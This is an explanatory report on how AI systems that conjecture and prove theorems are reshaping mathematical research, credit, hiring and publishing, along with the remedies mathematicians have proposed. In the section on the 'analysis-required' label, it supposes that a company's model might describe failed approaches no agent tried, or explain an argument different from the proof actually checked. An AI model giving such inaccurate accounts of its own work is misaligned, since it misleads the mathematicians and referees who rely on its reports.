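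Mathematicians have worked on problems posed by machines since the 1980s, when Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti looked for inequalities that held in every network it tested. In 1988, Fan Chung proved one of its conjectures, that the average distance between two points in a connected network is never greater than the largest number of points with no two directly joined. A successor, TxGraffiti, has produced conjectures for about ten years, and *In Reverie Together* (2025) lists published results in several parts of graph theory that began with them. FirstPrinciples reports that some of the proofs needed substantial new analysis. However, these successes came from programs that search for inequalities, in a field where it is easy to test many examples.

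Systems based on language models cover more of mathematics. The table includes two earlier systems whose results Das summarises.

| System | Conjectures produced | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check system for a class of groups | 792 | About 420 distinct, of which 40 had no counterexample in the tests |
| LeanConjecturer | More than 12,000 | About 3,700 valid and not provable by simple automatic methods |
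| HypothesiX, June 2026 | 78, on prime numbers | Numerical support for some |
| MECA, July 2026 | 100, in several fields | An automated prover proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved |

Das based the case for HypothesiX on a test proposed by Bryan Birch, whose famous conjecture with Peter Swinnerton-Dyer grew out of computer calculations. To pass, an AI system must discover, without human intervention, a concrete mathematical structure important enough to start new research. Das asked HypothesiX, which uses GPT-5, for a simple but non-trivial inequality between the number of primes and the number of twin primes.

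HypothesiX responded by defining a new function, B_Q(x). Every twin pair after 3 and 5 has one prime just below a multiple of 6 and one just above. The number of pairs up to x therefore can't be much larger than the number of primes of the rarer kind up to x, which is B_6(x). For larger Q, B_Q(x) is calculated by grouping the primes up to x by their remainder when divided by Q, leaving out those that divide Q, and adding up the smaller count from each suitable pair of remainders. HypothesiX conjectured that there are at most B_Q(x) + 2 twin pairs up to x, for any x from 7 upwards and any Q that is a multiple of 6 with no repeated prime factor.

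The conjecture is false, though Das checked it for Q = 30 and Q = 210, with x up to a million, and wrote that current methods could not prove it. A counterexample is Q = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 and x = 13. There are three twin pairs up to 13 (3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 11 and 13). But 13 is the only one of these primes that doesn't divide Q, and it can't form a pair alone, so B_Q(13) is 0 and the conjecture allows only two pairs. Allowing for the pairs that contain a prime factor of Q makes the statement true, but then it follows almost immediately from the definition. Das hopes the function will lead to a new sieve method. Only other people's work could show that it passes the last part of Birch's test.

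*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened out weak conjectures more carefully. Some of its agents looked for partial arguments for or against a candidate, while others criticised the candidate and the arguments. The system kept a conjecture only if it had a real partial argument and a clearly stated gap. In one test, the agents tried to guess the main results of 20 recent papers, reading seven older papers for each. They scored 69 out of 100 on average, against 48 for a simpler system that drafted and revised its guesses. The agents couldn't look up the recent papers, but the underlying model may have seen them in training.

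The prover left 54 conjectures unresolved after five hours on each. Long and colleagues found that 44 of these were well posed but technically hard, while the other ten had some defect, such as a missing assumption. This is good evidence that the system can write precise problems, but weak evidence that the problems are fruitful. A stronger prover might settle many of the 44 quickly. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier systems, which aim to find mathematical objects rather than choose problems with "high taste".

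*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino et al., 2025) tested whether AI can recognise an interesting problem by comparing 12 language models' ratings of school contest problems with people's. The models' average ratings matched those of 63 online participants fairly well, in some cases about as well as one half of the participants matched the other. But the reasoning models almost always rated harder problems as more interesting, whereas people's ratings of difficulty and interest were only moderately related. This is a serious weakness if difficulty has become a poor guide to whether a problem is good.

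Models also wrote 90 contest problems. After the researchers removed the invalid ones, 30 new participants rated the rest at about 60 out of 100 for interest. Even the most accurate model predicted these ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.34. The study's raters were online participants and Olympiad contestants, so their opinions don't show what a research mathematician would want to work on.

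Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used mathematicians' own choices instead. Contributors to Lean's main library mark some theorems as the main results of a file. A simple statistical model, using features such as the length of the proof and the number of subfields it draws on, ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one in 78% of pairs. A language model that saw only the statements did so in 76%. Including how often later theorems used a result did not improve the prediction.

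The method did much worse at the choices involved in posing a problem. Gangloff mixed real theorems with close variants written by a language model and removed clues from the surrounding text. The statistical model then picked the real theorem 33% of the time, compared with 21% by chance. It was also poor at predicting which new definitions mathematicians would value, because their value depended mainly on later use, which the form of the definition didn't reveal. Riemann's curved spaces were a new concept of this sort, so Gangloff's result fits Avigad's point that nobody could have scored the lecture at the time.

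Experts have rarely assessed research problems posed by AI. Das singles out an earlier project in which Alex Davies and colleagues trained models to find patterns in knot theory and representation theory and had expert mathematicians assess the resulting conjectures. The newer systems produce far more conjectures than experts could assess this way.

### A golden age or a dark age

Francesco Maggi of the University of Texas at Austin describes two possible futures in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics* (2026). In the golden age, AI strengthens a new generation of scientists, who develop new expertise and keep research open, collaborative and intellectually independent. In the dark age, scientific output also rises sharply at first, but independent human research dwindles. A few people or organisations produce most new knowledge and understand it less and less.

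Output rises in both futures, so a growing number of solved problems doesn't show which one is arriving. The important differences are whether people still learn to do research, whether they share it, and whether anyone outside a few companies can work independently. Maggi thinks these depend on choices and that reality will probably mix the two futures. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) says that a future in which human understanding stalls is plausibly the default if academic mathematics doesn't adapt. Ben Green, Tao's co-author on the theorem about primes, told a Royal Society meeting that a golden age was possible but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*.

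Maggi also raises the possibility that AI does best where it can draw on a rich literature. Hundreds of brilliant mathematicians had written about Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis before AI solved them. If so, a new question with few papers behind it might stay open longer. The follow-up to the Jacobian conjecture is a discouraging example, but it was close to well-studied work. Maggi says the idea is hard to test because AI companies are not open about how their models work.

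### Facts and purposes

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Specialists can check Sahai's claim that AI's proofs contain new ideas by comparing the proofs with earlier literature. They can also count the questions that follow from AI's solutions, and in a few years they will know whether anyone has built on a conjecture from a system like MECA. For now, Tao's critics are right that new questions keep appearing, but Tao has the better case on speed because nobody has shown a quick way to tell which ones are fruitful.

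Other disagreements would remain whatever the evidence showed. If AI posed a thousand excellent problems every year and solved each one within a week, the stock of open problems would never shrink, and mathematical knowledge would grow faster than ever. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to uncover a great deal of highly interesting mathematics. They find this extremely exciting but say it comes with a great sacrifice. Litt argues that human understanding can deepen even as producing interesting mathematics depends less on it. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands, insist that people must still understand results and judge their value.

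This would be plenty for someone who mainly wants theorems. But Tao values problems for what people learn while working on them, and in a week they would have barely started learning.

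## What remedies have been proposed or adopted?

Tao calls a ban on AI in mathematics technically infeasible. Nobody can tell from a finished proof who or what found it, so a ban couldn't be enforced against people who hid their use of AI. Calegari says mathematicians have much more control over hiring, publishing and training than over "trillion-dollar companies". Most of the remedies proposed since September would therefore change what mathematicians reward, and only a few depend on the companies.

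### The "analysis-required" label

Tao himself proposes labeling some open problems "analysis-required". An answer to one of these would earn little credit without an illuminating explanation. He compares this to food banks that no longer accept food just because it is edible. A food bank that is short of food can't be choosy, but once it has plenty, poor donations only take up shelf space and volunteers' time. Unreadable proofs similarly take up referees' time.

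The question of whether all ten digits of pi appear equally often would be a good candidate for the label. Suppose a company announces that they do and offers ten million lines of Lean. One possible set of rules would also require:

1. A formal statement short enough for experts to check by eye.
2. An account of the main idea that a number theorist could read in a day.
3. The step that uses a special property of pi, and whether the argument also works for the square root of 2.
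4. The most obvious approaches, and where each one fails.
5. A named person who understands the argument and will answer questions about it.

Lean can check the proof but none of these five items. The person who posed the problem could judge them, or whoever keeps the list could choose a few specialists to do it. The judges might give the explanation to a colleague who hasn't seen the full proof and ask for a similar proof about the square root of 2. If the colleague can write one, or can say exactly which step fails, they have learned a method from the explanation.

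A company could follow these rules without explaining much. A language model can write a friendly introduction, describe failed approaches that no agent tried, and explain a neat argument that differs from the one Lean checked, similar to the mismatch Hansen alleges in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. The named person could even repeat answers that a model had supplied. Judges could catch some of this by asking live questions, such as what goes wrong without a particular assumption. But if three specialists spent ten hours each on every one of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, they would need more than 11,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work, so the label would be practical only for a small number of problems.

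Labelling could slow the depletion of those problems, because a labelled problem would stay on the list until somebody explained the answer. Lei and Ren, who claimed no original contribution to Navier–Stokes, would get credit for finishing the solution. But some true statements may have no illuminating explanation. There may be no good reason why the colouring of whole numbers first fails at 7,825, for example, and requiring one would then keep that problem open for ever.

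The label would also have little effect on a company that doesn't need mathematicians' approval. OpenAI named no human authors on its Navier–Stokes paper and declined to claim the prize, but the result brought it worldwide publicity.

### Credit for explaining

Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, wants universities to give "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given to proofs of open problems. A motivated explanation is any work whose main aim is to answer the question "how would you think of that?", even if only experts can follow it. Unlike a proof, which normally starts with definitions, it introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, and it may begin with a wrong idea that needs repair.

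Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes shows the difference. A proof can begin by multiplying together any finite list of primes and adding 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of its prime factors are on the list. The proof is complete, but a reader may wonder why anyone would think of multiplying the primes.

A motivated explanation would start with the aim, which is to find a number that no prime on the list divides. With 2, 3 and 5, you might try their product, 30, which is the worst possible choice because all three divide it. But the next multiple of 2 after 30 is two steps away, the next multiple of 3 is three steps away and the next multiple of 5 is five steps away, so none of them divides 31. You might then guess that this method always produces a new prime. It doesn't, since

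2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509.

But 59 and 509 are both primes that were not on the list, and the theorem needs only one.

Sanderson admits that nobody can check such an explanation as strictly as a proof and writes that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". He thinks it is enough in practice to ask whether the reader can see where each new idea comes from. Hiring committees may find this test harder to apply than he expects, because a fluent explanation can make an idea seem natural without helping anyone use it.

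One advantage of his proposal for AI-generated proofs is that the explanation doesn't have to be the true history of the discovery. Sanderson likes "discovery fiction", Michael Nielsen's term for an account of how somebody could have found an idea. Mathematicians can write one even if a company never publishes its agents' messages.

The lack of credit is an obstacle. Sanderson's example is *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a book that took up about half of Tim Gowers's working time for about five years. Gowers said that Fields Medallists feel freer to take on such projects, and that he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without the medal.

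In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should respond to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends crediting mathematicians who turn a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. The participants also want the profession to stop placing the most value on proving a result first, especially when an AI tool can produce the argument with little work. Departments can adopt these recommendations immediately, but the summit could not require them to.

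### Tao's "Math 2.0"

In his "Math 2.0" lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao described how AI could sustain the mathematical community and help people apply mathematics to the real world. He had planned the lecture more than a year earlier as a talk on machine-assisted proof, but changed it significantly because of recent events.

Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being the first to find a proof and more on explaining, refereeing and connecting results. He divides work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to understand and accept it, and making it part of the field's standard theory. In the last stage, people look for a more natural statement or a better proof and connect the result with what they already know. Tao thinks AI will struggle to speed up this stage, according to *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至* (文婷, 2026), a Chinese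 account of the lecture. If AI speeds up only the earlier stages, mathematicians will end up with more proofs than they can digest. Tao also repeated his call for reports of AI's successes to include failed attempts and computing costs.

Tao also suggested using AI for experiments too large for people to do by hand. In a talk at Harvard in November, he compared existing research on mathematical methods to medicine based on individual case studies. With AI, mathematicians could try one method on a thousand problems and see where it works, as a drug trial tests one drug on a thousand patients. At present, "you need a thousand grad students for that", he joked in FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*.

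Such an experiment could help rebuild the difficulty landscape. Suppose a team tries a method from sieve theory on 1,000 questions about primes. It settles 300, makes some progress on 200, and fails on 500, including 400 that fail at the same step. A supervisor might infer from those 400 failures that the field lacks an idea at that step, and a student could look for it. The attempts in First Proof cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. At that rate, the whole experiment might cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, far less than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. Mathematicians could run it and publish the failures themselves, using public models.

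Tao also co-founded the SAIR Foundation, which is developing open AI models for mathematicians. According to 文婷, the first models will help with everyday tasks such as following a difficult argument, checking citations, exploring examples and formalising proofs. In October Tao said they would be released soon. If they are good enough, they could also help mathematicians keep their drafts private.

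### Conference papers

Theoretical computer scientists have changed the rules of one of their leading conferences, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, nobody may submit more than five papers. All submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

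STOC's two previous editions drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 showed 1,665. The new rules did not keep the number down, though it might have been higher without them. A limit of five restrains only the most prolific authors, and someone who used to submit one paper can now submit two or three with AI's help.

The committee's main concern was understanding, which the submission count barely measures. The videos at least require one author to spend some time on an explanation, but that author could read an AI-written script. Reviewers would also need about 277 hours to watch all 1,665 videos once if each lasted ten minutes. To test whether the videos are useful, the committee could invite some authors to answer questions live and check whether a good video predicts good answers.

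### Jobs and doctoral training

Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who writes for the blog Computational Complexity, describes a related proposal in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). A group of theory faculty urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The group presumably chose that date because a long list of papers became weak evidence of ability after it. A candidate would gain nothing from using AI to write a fourth paper after that date and would have a good reason to study the other three.

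Etingof and Gerovitch also propose that departments judge people through talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work. They want to replace an "ownership culture", based on priority and lists of publications, with one that values judgement and deep understanding. A candidate can't easily get an AI system to answer an unexpected question at a blackboard. But interviews favour people who speak confidently, and a committee with 300 applicants can question only a few at length, so it would probably still use papers to draw up the shortlist.

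Participants in the Harvard summit made two suggestions that address problems the hiring proposals leave out. Harvard CMSA recommends credit for opening new research directions and for formulating new questions and conjectures. This is one of the few recommendations that could directly increase the supply of fruitful problems, although a committee would have to judge a question years before anyone knew how fruitful it was. Harvard CMSA also suggests that departments accept research statements that omit future plans, so that job applicants could keep their best ideas private without looking unambitious. This would protect young mathematicians from being overtaken, but it would also accept some of the secrecy that Tao feared.

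The most useful recommendation for doctoral students may be to value independent proofs and meaningful partial progress even when they overlap with AI-generated work. If AI solved a student's thesis problem after the student had spent three years on it, the student could still get credit for what they had learned. Universities would have to apply this consistently, because a student who relied on it in one department might later apply for a job in another that still counted only new theorems.

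### What the companies have offered

OpenAI has made the most visible response to mathematicians' complaints. It approached some mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group, AGMAI, instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the group's nine members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. He concedes that companies can ignore the group's advice.

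Under AGMAI's standard for releasing results, a mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands the paper yet, the company whose model produced it should find and cite the papers that first introduced the ideas, even if the model rediscovered them independently, and have a model rewrite the proof in a normal mathematical style. The company should also help pay for the work of understanding the result. AGMAI wants existing non-profit institutions to distribute that money so that the companies don't decide what mathematicians study.

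OpenAI published its 722 papers a week after these recommendations appeared.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on private models | Published results from a private model |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, but said it was exploring alternatives hosted by the community |
| A record of later changes | Set up a procedure for revisions and kept a public history |
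| Prompts, a summary of the reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and average computing for all |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems, without listing the failures |
| Proper citations and readable writing | Promised to improve both in future releases |

This was more than OpenAI had disclosed in August, and OpenAI credits AGMAI's advice. The disclosure is the clearest evidence so far that mathematicians can influence what an AI company discloses. But OpenAI followed the recommendations that were easiest for it to follow. It also chose a date that left only a week to rewrite hundreds of papers, which was too short to do it properly.

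OpenAI had given some advance notice on 21 September, when it said it had been discussing how best to inform mathematicians so that the field could prepare. But it didn't name the problems it had solved, so mathematicians in every field had reason to worry but couldn't tell whether to change topic.

OpenAI may have feared that if it named a problem, a rival would solve it before OpenAI's own proof was ready, as Anthropic had solved the unit-distance problem within a week of hearing it was possible. OpenAI could have named the problems and published a digital fingerprint of each proof, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. Students working on those problems would have known immediately that they had been solved, and OpenAI could later have shown that it already had the proofs.

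Capucci (2026) summarises AGMAI as saying that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. A supervisor could then try a thesis problem on the models before giving it to a student, which would partly make up for the missing lists of failures. But everyone else could try the problem too, so wider access might also use up good open problems faster. OpenAI's free access for selected academics is a small step in this direction, but its strongest mathematical model was still private in October.

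In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), Dimitris Koukoulopoulos of the University of Montreal proposes that governments pay for leading AI infrastructure for academic research. He points to Canada's commitment to build up its own computing capacity and to the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories". Public models would make it easier to publish prompts and failures, but governments would need years to build such facilities and have to keep replacing the hardware.

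Anthropic and Google don't appear to have made comparable commitments to mathematicians since the warning. In November, Alpöge released much less with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis than AGMAI asks for when nobody can read the full proof.

### Working with the companies or refusing

The day after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It called the release "a demonstration of power" and accused the company of ignoring AGMAI's central request, that companies not test advanced problems on internal models.

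By 21 October the association had 1,008 members, 654 of whom did not use AI in their research, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). That is a respectable number for a new organisation, but far fewer than the nearly 8,000 mathematicians who had endorsed the Fields medallists' declaration a month earlier. OpenAI could lose advisers and recruits in a boycott, which could also do some damage to its reputation. But a boycott is unlikely to slow the depletion of open problems, because the company's agents can solve published problems without help from the people who posed them.

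Hairer argues for talking to the companies. If mathematicians refuse to say how a result should be released, he writes, they can hardly complain when a company releases it badly. He also expects that a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. Jérôme Buzzi commented on Hairer's post that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested. The October release partly supports both men, since OpenAI changed some of its practices but left much of the writing and attribution for later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the group's own mathematicians called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

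Professional bodies have mostly favoured engagement with AI. In September the International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (ICIAM) called for active engagement instead of resistance or uncritical acceptance. It wants mathematics to supply the methods for verifying AI systems, controlling their errors and measuring their uncertainty. This is a good argument for funding mathematicians, but it doesn't help them find new problems. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, a report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences that Tao (2026) quotes, gives priority to education and skills, independent verification and access to AI.

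The Leiden Declaration predates Tao's warning. Its companion paper, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026), makes recommendations about the profession's values, practice and teaching, and about technology and ethics. It appeared in March, two months before AI disproved the unit-distance conjecture. Like the ICIAM statement, it depends on universities, funders and companies choosing to act on it.

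| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Who would have to comply | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Analysis-required" label | Depletion and credit | People who keep problem lists, and companies that want academic credit | No reported trial |
| Credit for motivated explanations | Credit and training | Hiring committees, journals and prize committees | Lei and Ren showed that such work is possible, but not that it leads to a job |
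| Trying one method on many problems | Depletion | Mathematicians with enough computing power | No reported results |
| STOC's rules | Credit and understanding | Authors and reviewers at one conference | Submissions roughly doubled |
| Considering fewer recent papers in hiring | Credit and training | Hiring committees | No reported results |
| AGMAI's release standard | Hidden methods and credit | AI companies | OpenAI followed part of it |
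| Equitable access or public models | Hidden methods | AI companies or governments | Free access for selected academics |
| Leiden and ICIAM recommendations | Mainly training and professional practice | Universities, funders and companies | No measured effect |
| Refusing to work with OpenAI | Hidden methods and credit | Mathematicians | More than 1,000 members, but no known change at OpenAI |

At Harvard, Tao advised students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose to get a job done, according to FAS Current. He uses AI for most of his own coding and literature searches but does the mathematics himself.
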